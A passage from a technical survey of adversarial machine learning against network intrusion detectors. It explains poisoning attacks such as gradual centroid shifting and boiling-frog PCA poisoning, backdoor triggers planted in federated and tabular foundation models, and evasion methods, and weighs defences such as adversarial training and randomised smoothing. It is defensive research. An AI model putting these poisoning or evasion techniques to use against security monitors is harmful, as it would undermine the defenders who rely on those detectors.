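The attacker's push stays constant, while the pull of the normal points grows as the centre moves away from them. The two balance when the displacement reaches $\nu/(1-\nu)$. Starting from zero, the solution is

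$$E(D_i) = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\,\right]$$

Here $i$ counts all the points that arrive, not only the attacker's. The expression in square brackets is at most 1, so the expected displacement never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$, however long the attacker continues. An attacker who needs a displacement of $D$ therefore requires a share of more than $D/(1+D)$.

For example, if a detector has $n = 1{,}000$ and an attack lies 1.2 radii from the centre, the attacker must move the centre 0.2 radii, which requires controlling more than one sixth of the traffic.

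| Attacker's share of points | Limit on expected displacement | Points that arrive before the detector accepts the attack | Points the attacker sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 200 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.25 | About 2,010 | About 400 |
| 10% | 0.11 | Never reached on average | – |

These figures are averages, so an attacker with slightly less than one sixth of the traffic might still succeed by chance, although this becomes less likely as $n$ increases.

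The result also depends on the detector forgetting old data. If it kept every point at equal weight, each new one would count for less than the last, and the displacement could not exceed $\ln(1 + i/n)$ even if the attacker supplied every new point. Moving the centre five radii would then take at least 147,000 points instead of 5,000. But such a detector would also adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

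### How false alarms limit the attacker

In the calculation above, the detector learns from every normal point. In practice, some normal points fall outside the accepted region once the centre has moved. The detector raises false alerts on them and does not learn from them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attacker can move it faster.

Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-positive rate. If it exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a time. They prove that the expected displacement then cannot exceed

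$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 10% of the traffic and a false-positive limit of 0.5%, this is 0.117, slightly above the 0.111 in the simpler calculation. To estimate the false-positive rate reliably, the detector can hold new training data for, say, 24 hours before learning from it. However, an attacker might exceed the limit on purpose to stop the detector from adapting.

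They tested the theory on 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 classes of web attack. According to the theory, the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, simulated poisoning succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

The number of requests an attacker must send to reach such a share depends on how busy the server is. To make up 15.2% of all requests, an attacker must send about 36 an hour to a server that receives 200 legitimate ones an hour, but about 179,000 an hour to one that receives a million. An attacker who can poison the detector on a quiet server may therefore be unable to do so on a busy one.

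### Poisoning other kinds of detector

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues poisoned an anomaly detector that monitors traffic volumes across a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns of variation in the data, treats those patterns as normal, and flags volumes that they do not explain.

The attacker in their study plans to flood one route through the network and first sends varying amounts of junk traffic along it. Ordinary PCA is sensitive to large variations, so after retraining, the detector treats big swings on that route as normal and is more likely to miss the flood. In a gradual version called the boiling frog attack, the detector retrains weekly and the attacker sends a little more junk each week. Moderate amounts of junk traffic substantially raised the attacker's chance of evading detection.

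Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces ordinary PCA with a version much less sensitive to extreme values, and changes how the detector sets its alert threshold. Poisoning had little effect on this detector, but the defence still requires most of the training data to be clean. Kloft and Laskov instead keep the learning rule and watch for signs that the detector has shifted.

Classifiers can also be poisoned gradually. In *BEBP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) generate points that the current classifier accepts as normal but that lie close to known attacks. Adding these points to the training data moves the boundary towards the attacks. The conference version, *Chronic Poisoning against Machine Learning Based IDSs Using Edge Pattern Detection* (2018), reports tests against several common learning algorithms and one published intrusion detection method, using synthetic data and three real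 network datasets. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, accuracy fell from over 95% to nearly 50%.

The attacker in this study can read the entire training set and knows every feature. The attacker's write access allows adding records, but not changing the features or labels of existing ones. An attacker with indirect access can also add records, but cannot read the dataset or be sure that the additions reach it. The fall in accuracy does not measure how many attacks the poisoned classifiers missed, because accuracy also depends on false alerts. Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that two of the datasets, KDD99 and Kyoto2006, do not represent modern networks or recent attacks.

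### Whether access to the training data is realistic

Only four of the published attack scenarios that Apruzzese and colleagues list involve poisoning. They consider this appropriate, because they regard reliable access to the training data as unrealistic. Their argument has four steps:

1. Poisoning requires some form of write access to the training data.
2. Direct write access requires breaking into a well-protected machine at the organisation or its vendor.
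3. Periodic retraining gives indirect write access to an attacker who already controls a machine in the network, but without read access this attacker cannot confirm that the detector learns from the traffic.
4. An attacker who cannot confirm this cannot carry out a poisoning attack.

The first two steps are convincing for a detector that trains on a private, fixed dataset, and the third is right about what the attacker can observe. The argument is weak where it infers from the attacker's uncertainty that the attack is impossible. An attacker does not need to know that a particular packet entered the training data, only that enough of the traffic probably did. If the organisation discards the traffic, the attacker has lost some time and bandwidth and risked discovery, but may otherwise be no worse off.

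Uncertainty about the centre's location makes the attack harder. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows where the centre is at every step and can therefore place each point exactly on the edge of the accepted region. They justify this by arguing that an attacker who observes traffic to the same application can collect roughly the same data as the detector. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to stay further inside the region, which slows progress, and must guess when the detector is ready to accept the final attack, raising an alert if the guess is wrong.

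Apruzzese and colleagues themselves describe organisations that build their normal training data from everyday traffic and update it periodically. An attacker with a foothold in such a network has some chance of influencing the detector. The argument that attackers are unlikely to have this influence is much stronger for a commercial product that a vendor trains elsewhere, unless the vendor also collects its customers' traffic.

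### Retraining against outdated evasions

Retraining can also work against an attacker. An evasion prepared on one model may fail after retraining because the boundary between normal and malicious traffic has moved. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), using the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, which divides its traffic by day.

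The researchers trained three detectors: a simple neural network, a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in its input, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. They retrained each detector daily on a random sample of the new day's data and all earlier days' data. The attacker had full knowledge of one day's model and used that knowledge to prepare evasions with FGSM, PGD and BIM. The researchers tested these evasions on that day's model and again after one and two rounds of retraining. The table shows the share of PGD attacks that each detector caught.

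| Detector | Before alteration | Same day's model | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| SVM | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The simple network recovered most of its detection rate after one retraining, although it still missed more than a tenth of the altered attacks. The convolutional network's detection rate had fallen less. Its accuracy dropped to 58.4% on the first day mainly because it raised false alerts on harmless traffic, and most of its later gain in accuracy came from raising fewer of them rather than from catching more attacks. The researchers had altered the entire test set, including the harmless traffic, whereas a real attacker can alter only their own traffic.

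The SVM's recovery is surprisingly complete. All three attack methods reduced its detection rate to zero on the first day, yet after one retraining its scores matched those before the attack to three decimal places. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the recoveries to movement of the decision boundary, but a small daily update would not normally make an evasion attack on a linear model completely ineffective. For the two neural networks, part of the recovery might come from replacing one trained model with another, even without new data. Comparing the retrained networks with networks trained on the original data from a different random start would show how much.

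elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that, against a constantly changing detector, a carefully calculated evasion may work little better than random noise. Their experiments do not include random changes of the same size, so this remains untested. They also expect retraining to have little effect on attackers who alter traffic blindly, because those attackers never relied on the model's gradients. And they cite research by Angioni and colleagues in which updating a model made it misclassify some altered inputs that the previous version had classified correctly.

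### The same retraining with a patient attacker

The retraining data in this experiment contained none of the attacker's traffic, so the experiment measures how retraining affects an attacker who prepares an evasion and uses it a day or two later. An attacker who sends harmless-looking traffic for several weeks benefits from retraining, because each round gives that traffic another chance to shift the detector. The paper's literature review also excludes work that deals only with poisoning, so its conclusion that attacks remain impractical applies to evasion.

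A defender who expects only evasion has reason to retrain often and replace old data quickly, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. For a centroid detector, this policy makes poisoning fastest. In the earlier example, an attacker with 20% of the traffic needed about 2,010 points to arrive when $n$ was 1,000. With $n$ at 10,000, the same shift takes about 20,100 points. Longer memory therefore delays the attacker, but the attacker can eventually move the centre just as far, because the limit of 0.25 radii does not depend on $n$.

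The daily retraining that elShehaby and Matrawy used falls between these extremes. It samples from all past days, so one day of poisoned traffic makes up a smaller share of the training data as the history grows. An attacker who contributed the same share of traffic every day would still eventually supply roughly that share of the training data.

Kloft and Laskov's precaution of holding back new data before training has a similar tradeoff. The delay gives the defender time to notice poisoning, but it also keeps an evasion prepared on the current model useful for longer. Testing whether retraining helps overall would require repeating the daily experiment with a second attacker, who cannot read the model but whose traffic enters each day's training data.

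In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and combine the results into a shared model, so a dishonest participant can influence training without breaking into a central dataset. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2020 attack by Nguyen and colleagues on a federated intrusion detector for internet-connected devices. The attack planted a backdoor, which makes a model classify malicious traffic as normal when it carries a particular marker, called a trigger.

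### Examples supplied at prediction time

In some newer models, data can influence decisions without any retraining. A tabular foundation model first learns from a large collection of tables. To use it as an intrusion detector, an organisation gives it labelled flows, called the context, along with the flow to classify. The context serves as training data, but the model's parameters stay fixed. Anyone who can change the context can therefore change the detector's next decision.

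*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on two intrusion detection datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Each context contained 2,000 flows, half of them malicious. The table shows three attacks on CIC-IDS2017 that assume the attacker has different powers over the context.

| What the attacker does to the context | Share of the context | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
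|---|---|---|---|
| Labels malicious flows as normal | 20% | 98.9% accuracy | 88.2% accuracy |
| Adds a trigger to some flows and labels them normal | 0.5% | 95.9% of malicious flows with the trigger pass as normal | 99.7% of malicious flows with the trigger pass as normal |
| Chooses genuine, correctly labelled flows that lie close to the opposite class | 20% | 99.6% accuracy | 99.7% accuracy |

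The backdoor needed only ten of the 2,000 flows. Even when the backdoor took up 20% of the context, both models classified over 99.8% of ordinary flows correctly, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal it. Choosing among genuine flows caused no systematic loss of accuracy, although Nassiri and colleagues tested only one way of choosing them.

Ten flows is a far smaller share than the 5.5% or more that Kloft and Laskov's attacker needed. A centroid detector averages all its data, so a small share can move it only a little. A more flexible model can learn a separate rule for the few examples that carry the trigger and leave its other decisions almost unchanged. Kloft and Laskov's limit therefore does not apply to such models.

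Nassiri and colleagues also ran the backdoor test on XGBoost, and none of the malicious flows with the trigger passed as normal. But they had trained XGBoost on clean data, so the experiment does not show that tabular foundation models are easier to poison than conventional ones. They cite work in which Pleiter and colleagues planted strong backdoors in XGBoost by poisoning its training data.

The trigger used by Nassiri and colleagues sets several features to ten standard deviations above their mean, and nobody checked whether real traffic could produce those values. Their attacker also controls the labels. Someone who only sends traffic can't do that, but could send harmless flows that carry a trigger and let the organisation correctly label them as normal. This attacker has more power than one who can only choose among existing flows, but less than one who can relabel malicious flows.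 Nassiri and colleagues did not test this attack, although it most closely matches the case where an organisation later trains on an attacker's traffic.

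## How defences rank under different attackers

Published scores do not form a single ranking of defences, because researchers have tested the defences against very different attackers. One defence, adversarial training, adds altered attacks with their correct labels to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise them. Others remove features, combine several models, use random noise to obtain a provable guarantee, or change the type of model.

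### Training on altered attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ is the set of model parameters, $x$ is a training sample with label $y$ from the data $D$, and $L$ is the loss, which measures the model's error. The inner part searches the set $S$ of permitted changes for the one that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on these worst cases. Training repeats the two steps, so the altered samples change as the model does.

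Adversarial training takes about 8 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training of a neural network. Two variants take less. In adversarial retraining, the defender produces the altered samples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. In adversarial fine-tuning, the defender trains the model on ordinary data and uses altered samples only for the last few rounds.

The set $S$ is the defender's guess at the attacker's feasible set. Training gives no assurance against changes outside $S$ that a real attacker can make, and the inner search can also miss evasions inside $S$. The benefit can be narrow. Rajhans and Khawarev's retrained XGBoost improved against the attack that had supplied its new samples but got worse against another.

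### Cheap examples for training, realistic attacks for testing

Realistic attacks, which must stay within the limits of real traffic or working software, take longer to run than unrealistic ones, and adversarial training needs thousands of examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore asked whether a defender could train on unrealistic examples and still withstand realistic attacks. They tested this on three text datasets, three botnet traffic datasets and one dataset of Windows programs.

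For text, the low-compute attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells important words. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. For botnets, the low-compute attack was PGD without traffic rules, and the realistic one was FENCE, Chernikova and Oprea's attack with linked features. For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which modifies the program file and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

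| Domain | Cheap attack, time per example | Realistic attack, time per example | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | PWWS, 0.57 s | 3.8 |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 |

At these speeds, 1,500 examples take PGD three seconds and AIMED about 19 hours.

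The next table gives robust accuracy, the share of altered samples that the model classifies correctly. For text, the "realistic" column shows results for models trained on TextFooler examples.

| Dataset | Attack in the test | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
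| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

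Training on unrealistic adversarial examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet detection. For text, the unrealistic examples gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement from TextFooler examples, and for malware they gave almost none. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the text training from 5 rounds to 20 and raised the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, but neither change produced a lasting gain.

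The botnet result is the most relevant to intrusion detection, but FENCE is itself a constrained feature-space attack, so the result shows that training on unconstrained feature edits protected against constrained ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted FENCE as realistic, yet in the malware test they classed MoEvA2, an attack of roughly the same kind, as unrealistic because it may not be possible to turn its feature values back into a program. All of MoEvA2's examples passed their rules for plausible features, but training on them left robust accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below that of the unhardened model. Whether the hardened botnet detectors would withstand altered packets is unknown.

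Dyrmishi and colleagues also report the perfect scores without a false-positive rate. They do report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random normal sample. Training with PGD barely changed the AUC, but AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so this result doesn't rule out more false alerts from the hardened detectors. The Rbot detector had an AUC of only 63.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that separates the classes so poorly could catch every altered sample by also flagging a large share of normal traffic.

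### Direction and size of the changes

To explain the differences between domains, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the cheap and realistic attacks move a sample. Cosine similarity measures whether they move it in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For size, they define a quantity called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

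The numerator is the distance from the original sample $x$ to its altered version $\hat{x}$. The denominator is the distance from $x$ to the nearest genuine sample that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means $\hat{x}$ is as far from $x$ as that genuine sample is.

| Dataset | Similarity of direction | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
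| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware row differs from the others. AIMED moved programs about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, and in a different direction, so training on PGD examples taught the model little about the regions AIMED reached.

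These two measures don't explain why botnet detectors gained full protection and text models only partial protection. The text attacks agree in direction about as closely as the botnet attacks do, and they are closer in size. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues also point out that TextFooler's examples spread over more of the space than DeepWordBug's. For botnets, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent on port 443. A model that learned not to rely on that feature would resist both attacks, but it might still be vulnerable to an attack that changes other features.

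Apart from the attacks, the domains also differ in their models and training. The text models were fine-tuned language models, the botnet detectors were neural networks with continuous adversarial training, and the malware detector was a random forest that the researchers retrained once. Since a random forest has no gradients, they generated the PGD examples on a separate neural network. Poor transfer from that network to the forest might explain part of PGD's failure in the malware domain, although MoEvA2, which does not need gradients, failed too.

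### Leaving out features the attacker controls

A detector cannot react to a feature that it does not read. Suppose that $u$ contains the features an attacker can change and $v$ contains the rest. If the detector uses only $v$, then

$$d(u', v) = d(u, v) \quad \text{for every } u'$$

and the detector's worst-case robustness against this attacker equals its ordinary detection rate. No search for evasions is necessary. The difficulty is finding features that belong in $v$.

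*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts traffic features into three groups by how much control a remote attacker has over them. Directly controllable features include the destination port, TCP flags and the sizes of packets the attacker sends. Indirectly controllable features, such as the average gap between packets in both directions, depend on the attacker's behaviour over time and on the other machine. Uncontrollable features include the number of bytes the server returns. Li counts 14 directly controllable features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 25 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 in RT-IoT2022, and reports that changing only directly controllable features was enough to evade language-model detectors more than 60% of the time on several datasets.

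Removing the first group of features would stop those edits completely, but it would not stop an attacker who delays packets. In the earlier flow of 11 packets, a longer wait changed the duration, mean gap and byte rate without changing the size or number of packets. Removing these timing features as well would leave little except the server's replies. Against a botnet operator who also runs the server, there may be no useful features left.

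The loss of accuracy from removing features can be small. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, removed nine of 38 features from an XGBoost detector to eliminate clues about which machine had generated the traffic in a dataset. A sender can also influence several of the nine, including packet lengths and the time-to-live value, which limits how far a packet can travel.

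| Features removed | Features left | F1 on the same network | F1 on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Time-to-live, packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| These and three TCP features | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 |

F1, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed on the original network because the remaining features carried enough of the same information. On the second network, removing packet lengths made the detector slightly worse, and the last removal then improved it greatly, so a defender can't assume that each removal will help. Atif and Ali tested evasion only on the final set of 29 features, so we can't tell from their results whether the removals made evasion harder.

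### A layered ensemble

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that an attack that evades one will not evade the others. Alatawi found that combining models without retraining them helped little. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, added a second layer and adversarial training. In their first layer, seven classifiers feed their outputs to another model, which makes the decision. If this layer classifies a flow as normal, an autoencoder trained on normal traffic checks it and raises an alert when the reconstruction error is too large.

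The researchers used two attacks. The first, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), used the gradients of a separate neural network. The second used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce altered attacks while another learns to recognise them. Both changed only the features that the researchers considered changeable, and neither targeted the finished ensemble. The assumed attacker therefore does not know about the second layer and relies on the attacks transferring to the ensemble.

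The ensemble trained on samples from these attacks, but the seven single classifiers it was compared with trained only on original data. Testing each component separately shows how much this difference matters.

| Components | Detection rate, NSL-KDD | Detection rate, UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 72.4% | 86.1% |
| With the autoencoder | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| With adversarial training | 90.3% | 99.8% |
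| With both | 93.0% | 99.97% |

Most of the gain comes from adversarial training. Once the first layer was adversarially trained, the autoencoder added 2.7 percentage points on NSL-KDD and 0.2 on UNSW-NB15. A fair test of the layered design would require adversarial training for the single classifiers too.

The detection rates also don't reflect the many false alerts. On unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic, the full system caught 99.97% of attacks, but its recall averaged over attacks and normal traffic was only 73.95%. If the average gives both classes equal weight, the system wrongly flagged about 52% of normal flows. The published precision and F1 are consistent with this estimate. A plain k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a flow by the most similar training examples, had a higher F1 than the ensemble on this dataset: 81.5% against 73.6% on unaltered traffic, 82.0% against 79.8% under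 the GAN attack, and 83.0% against 78.1% under FGSM.

The second layer's threshold may be part of the problem. Soltani and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation data. If those data are normal traffic, the autoencoder alone flags about 5% of the normal flows it receives, or up to 50,000 false alerts a day on a network with a million daily flows.

An adaptive attacker would search for attacks that evade both layers at once. Soltani and colleagues did not run that search, so their results don't measure how much harder, if at all, the autoencoder makes it.

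### Guarantees from random noise

The evidence for the defences so far comes from tests with particular attacks. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the detector's decision. Most certificates for traffic detectors use randomised smoothing, which works with almost any model. The smoothed detector makes many copies of a flow's features, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

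If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of the most common answer is at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, then the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $R$ is the certified radius. The guarantee covers every change inside the radius, so it holds however much the attacker knows. It applies to the smoothed detector, not the original model. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the detector estimates $p$ from a sample.

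Li applied this method to detectors that turn each flow's features into text and classify the text with a language model. Li added noise only to the directly controllable features. Li used 200 noisy copies to estimate $p$ and 20 more to choose the answer, so each certified decision requires 220 runs of a large language model. Even if all 200 copies agree, the cautious estimate of $p$ is about 0.966, which limits the radius to about 0.46 when $\sigma$ is 0.25.

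When the language models had trained only on clean flows, their certified accuracy, the share of samples with a correct and certified answer, was between 14% and 57%. After training with noisy copies, it reached 68% to 100% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and HIKARI-2021 at the lowest noise level. On RT-IoT2022, it stayed at or below 24% until Li added more noisy copies to the training, which raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other. Choosing the noisy features at random instead of by whether an attacker can control them changed certified accuracy by two percentage points or less on average. Matching the training noise to the certification noise therefore mattered more for certified accuracy than the choice of features, although that choice still determines what the certificate covers.

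A certificate covers an attacker who can change each of $k$ features by up to $\varepsilon$ only if its radius is at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. With 14 features and a limit of 0.05, or 5% of each feature's range, the required radius is 0.19. Li's certificates reach this radius for 55% to 100% of samples on the two datasets, depending on the model and noise level. Li's attacker model also includes a limit of 0.15, which requires a radius of 0.56, more than any certificate can reach at the lowest noise level.

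A more basic problem is that the proof assumes all features outside the first group stay fixed, and changes to real packets can break that assumption. Padding a request changes the number of bytes sent, which is in that group, but it also changes the flow's byte rate, which is outside it. Delays change other features outside the group. Setting a TCP flag changes a value from 0 to 1, which is more than the median radius at any noise level Li reports. The certificate therefore doesn't cover some of the easiest changes an attacker can make to traffic.

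Ordinary smoothing also gives every feature the same radius, even though a small change in duration may matter much more than a small change in packet size. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) learn a different amount of noise for each feature. They report an average radius, across all features and samples, of 0.42 for Kitsune on Mirai data, compared with 0.20 for ordinary smoothing. For ACID, a classifier that sorts attacks into known types, the average was 0.19 on one kind of flooding attack, compared with 0.14 for ordinary smoothing. Certifying 1,000 Kitsune samples took about 20 seconds, while a more exact method took almost four hours.

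A larger average radius does not always mean better protection, because the certified region may extend furthest along features the attacker cannot change and remain narrow along those the attacker can. Wang and colleagues also certify only the traffic that Kitsune judges normal, reasoning that flagged samples lie far from the boundary. But for evasion, the important guarantee is that a flagged attack stays flagged. A certificate on traffic judged normal shows only that small changes will not make it trigger an alert, which would also be true of an attack that had already evaded detection. The ACID results are more useful here because they include certificates for traffic classified as attacks.

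In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can pad packets, delay them and insert dummy ones, and their smoothing procedure makes the same kinds of change. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods against three types of attack that combine these operations, across six detectors and two datasets. These changes are much closer to what a network attacker can do than independent noise on features. The proof covers only a limited amount of padding, delay and insertion, so an attacker willing to make larger changes could leave the certified region.

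### Language models and decision trees

A defender can also choose a type of model that happens to resist evasion. Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that they adapted to read flows as lists of feature names and values. Their attacker has no access to either detector. The attacker knows the features and the average $\mu$ of normal flows in the training data, and moves each attack flow part of the way towards that average:

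$$x'(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\mu$$

For example, if an attack flow lasts 2 seconds and the average normal flow lasts 10, a strength of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ raises the duration to 3.6 seconds. The attack alters 23 of the 29 features. It keeps values non-negative, rounds packet and byte counts, and leaves categories such as the protocol unchanged. These rules do not ensure that any sequence of packets could produce the altered feature values.

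XGBoost and RoBERTa performed almost equally on unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic. The next table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates. At every attack strength, XGBoost flagged 0.6% of normal flows and RoBERTa flagged 0.8%.

| Strength of the attack | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 53% | 92% |
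| 0.20 | 45% | 94% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 87% |

XGBoost catches more attacks at strength 0.40 than at 0.20. Atif and Ali suggest that as the strength increases, a flow crosses one tree threshold after another, and some of these crossings turn the decision back to "attack". A real attacker would not have to use the full strength. One who could choose any strength up to 0.70 would choose 0.20 against XGBoost and 0.40 against RoBERTa, so the detectors' robustness scores against that attacker are at most 45% and 81%. Choosing the best strength for each flow could lower both scores further.

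At full strength, every altered flow becomes identical to the average normal flow, which XGBoost passes and RoBERTa flags. Atif and Ali rightly draw no conclusion about robustness from this single point, but it raises a question about RoBERTa's other results. An average of many flows may combine values that never occur together in a real flow, and RoBERTa may be detecting those combinations instead of the attack. If so, its advantage could shrink against real packets, whose features would be consistent with one another.

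Atif and Ali recommend RoBERTa to operators who worry mainly about an adaptive attacker, but their own attack is not adaptive because it does not use either model. They suggest that a stronger attacker would move each flow towards a similar normal flow instead of the overall average. They also trained RoBERTa only once for each dataset, while they repeated the XGBoost tests with four random seeds. In Li's tests, several language models trained only on clean traffic became unreliable under random noise. The two studies do not contradict each other, since their models and datasets differ, but together they do not support a general claim that language models resist evasion.

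The order reversed when the detectors were tested on unaltered traffic from a different network. Trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both caught 87% of attacks, but XGBoost flagged 27% of normal flows and RoBERTa 78%. With the datasets swapped, neither did better than chance. RoBERTa was also about 5,800 times slower, at roughly a hundred flows per second, which is too slow to check all traffic on a busy network.

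### Which attackers each defence has faced

In the table below, "tested" means the researchers ran the attack or proved a robustness guarantee against it, "implied" means the result follows from the defence's design or from a test with a stronger attacker, and "untested" means the work in that row does not settle the question. An attacker with full knowledge also knows the defence.

| Defence | Feature edits prepared without access to the defended detector | Feature edits with full knowledge | Changes to real packets or programs |
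|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training for botnet detectors (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Implied: high detection, if FENCE missed few evasions | Tested: 100% caught, false-positive rate unknown | Untested |
| PGD retraining for malware detectors (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Tested: 76.8% caught, against 76.3% without it |
| Removing controllable features | Implied: no effect from edits to the removed features | Implied: no effect from edits to the removed features | Untested: other features may change too |
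| Layered ensemble (Soltani and colleagues) | Tested: high detection, with many false alerts | Untested | Untested |
| Smoothing of controllable features (Li) | Implied: at least the certified share | Tested: 55–100% certified for changes up to 0.05 on two datasets | Untested: other features may change too |
| Smoothing of packet changes (Yan and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Tested: stronger guarantees than earlier methods |
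| RoBERTa instead of XGBoost (Atif and Ali) | Tested: 94% caught against 45% at strength 0.20 | Untested | Untested |

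## Two 2026 studies with opposite verdicts on random forests

Two studies published in 2026 support opposite choices between a random forest and a neural network. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues report that a forest with 99.98% accuracy lost 73 percentage points under a perturbation of 0.01, while a network they call convolutional kept 95.48%. They recommend the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) found that a forest still detected more than 99% of altered attacks at a limit of 0.2, and that the convolutional network was weaker.

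| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ACI-IoT-2023, traffic from connected devices | CIC-IDS2017, a corrected release without duplicates |
| Features the detector reads | 30, including flow ID, ports and timestamp | 82, without flow ID, addresses, ports or timestamp |
| Features open to change | All 30 | 42 that Zaro considers under the attacker's control |
| Scaling | Standard deviations of the raw values | Standard deviations of the values' logarithms |
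| Limit on each change | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2, with 0.5 as a stress test |
| Knowledge of the forest | None, but a surrogate trained on the same data | Unlimited queries, and full knowledge in two of the searches |
| Knowledge of the neural networks | Full | Full, or unlimited queries |
| Search against the forest | FGSM and PGD samples prepared on the network | Transferred samples, queries, a search of the trees' thresholds, and an exact search |
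| Search against the neural networks | FGSM and PGD | Transferred samples, PGD and queries |
| Flows altered | The whole test set | Attacks only |
| Metric | Accuracy over 12 classes of traffic | Share of attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate |

### Missed attacks or false alarms

Raj and colleagues altered all 246,283 flows in their test set, of which 66,299 (26.9%) were harmless. When an altered harmless flow triggers an alert, accuracy falls but no attack has evaded detection. Accuracy also falls when the detector misclassifies one kind of attack as another, although the security team still gets an alert.

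False alarms cannot explain the forest's collapse, because errors on every harmless flow would cost only 26.9 of the 73 points. The published figures suggest that the forest instead labelled almost everything as normal. A model that did so for every flow would have an accuracy of 26.9% and an F1, averaged over the classes by size, of

$$0.269 \times \frac{2 \times 0.269}{1 + 0.269} \approx 0.114$$

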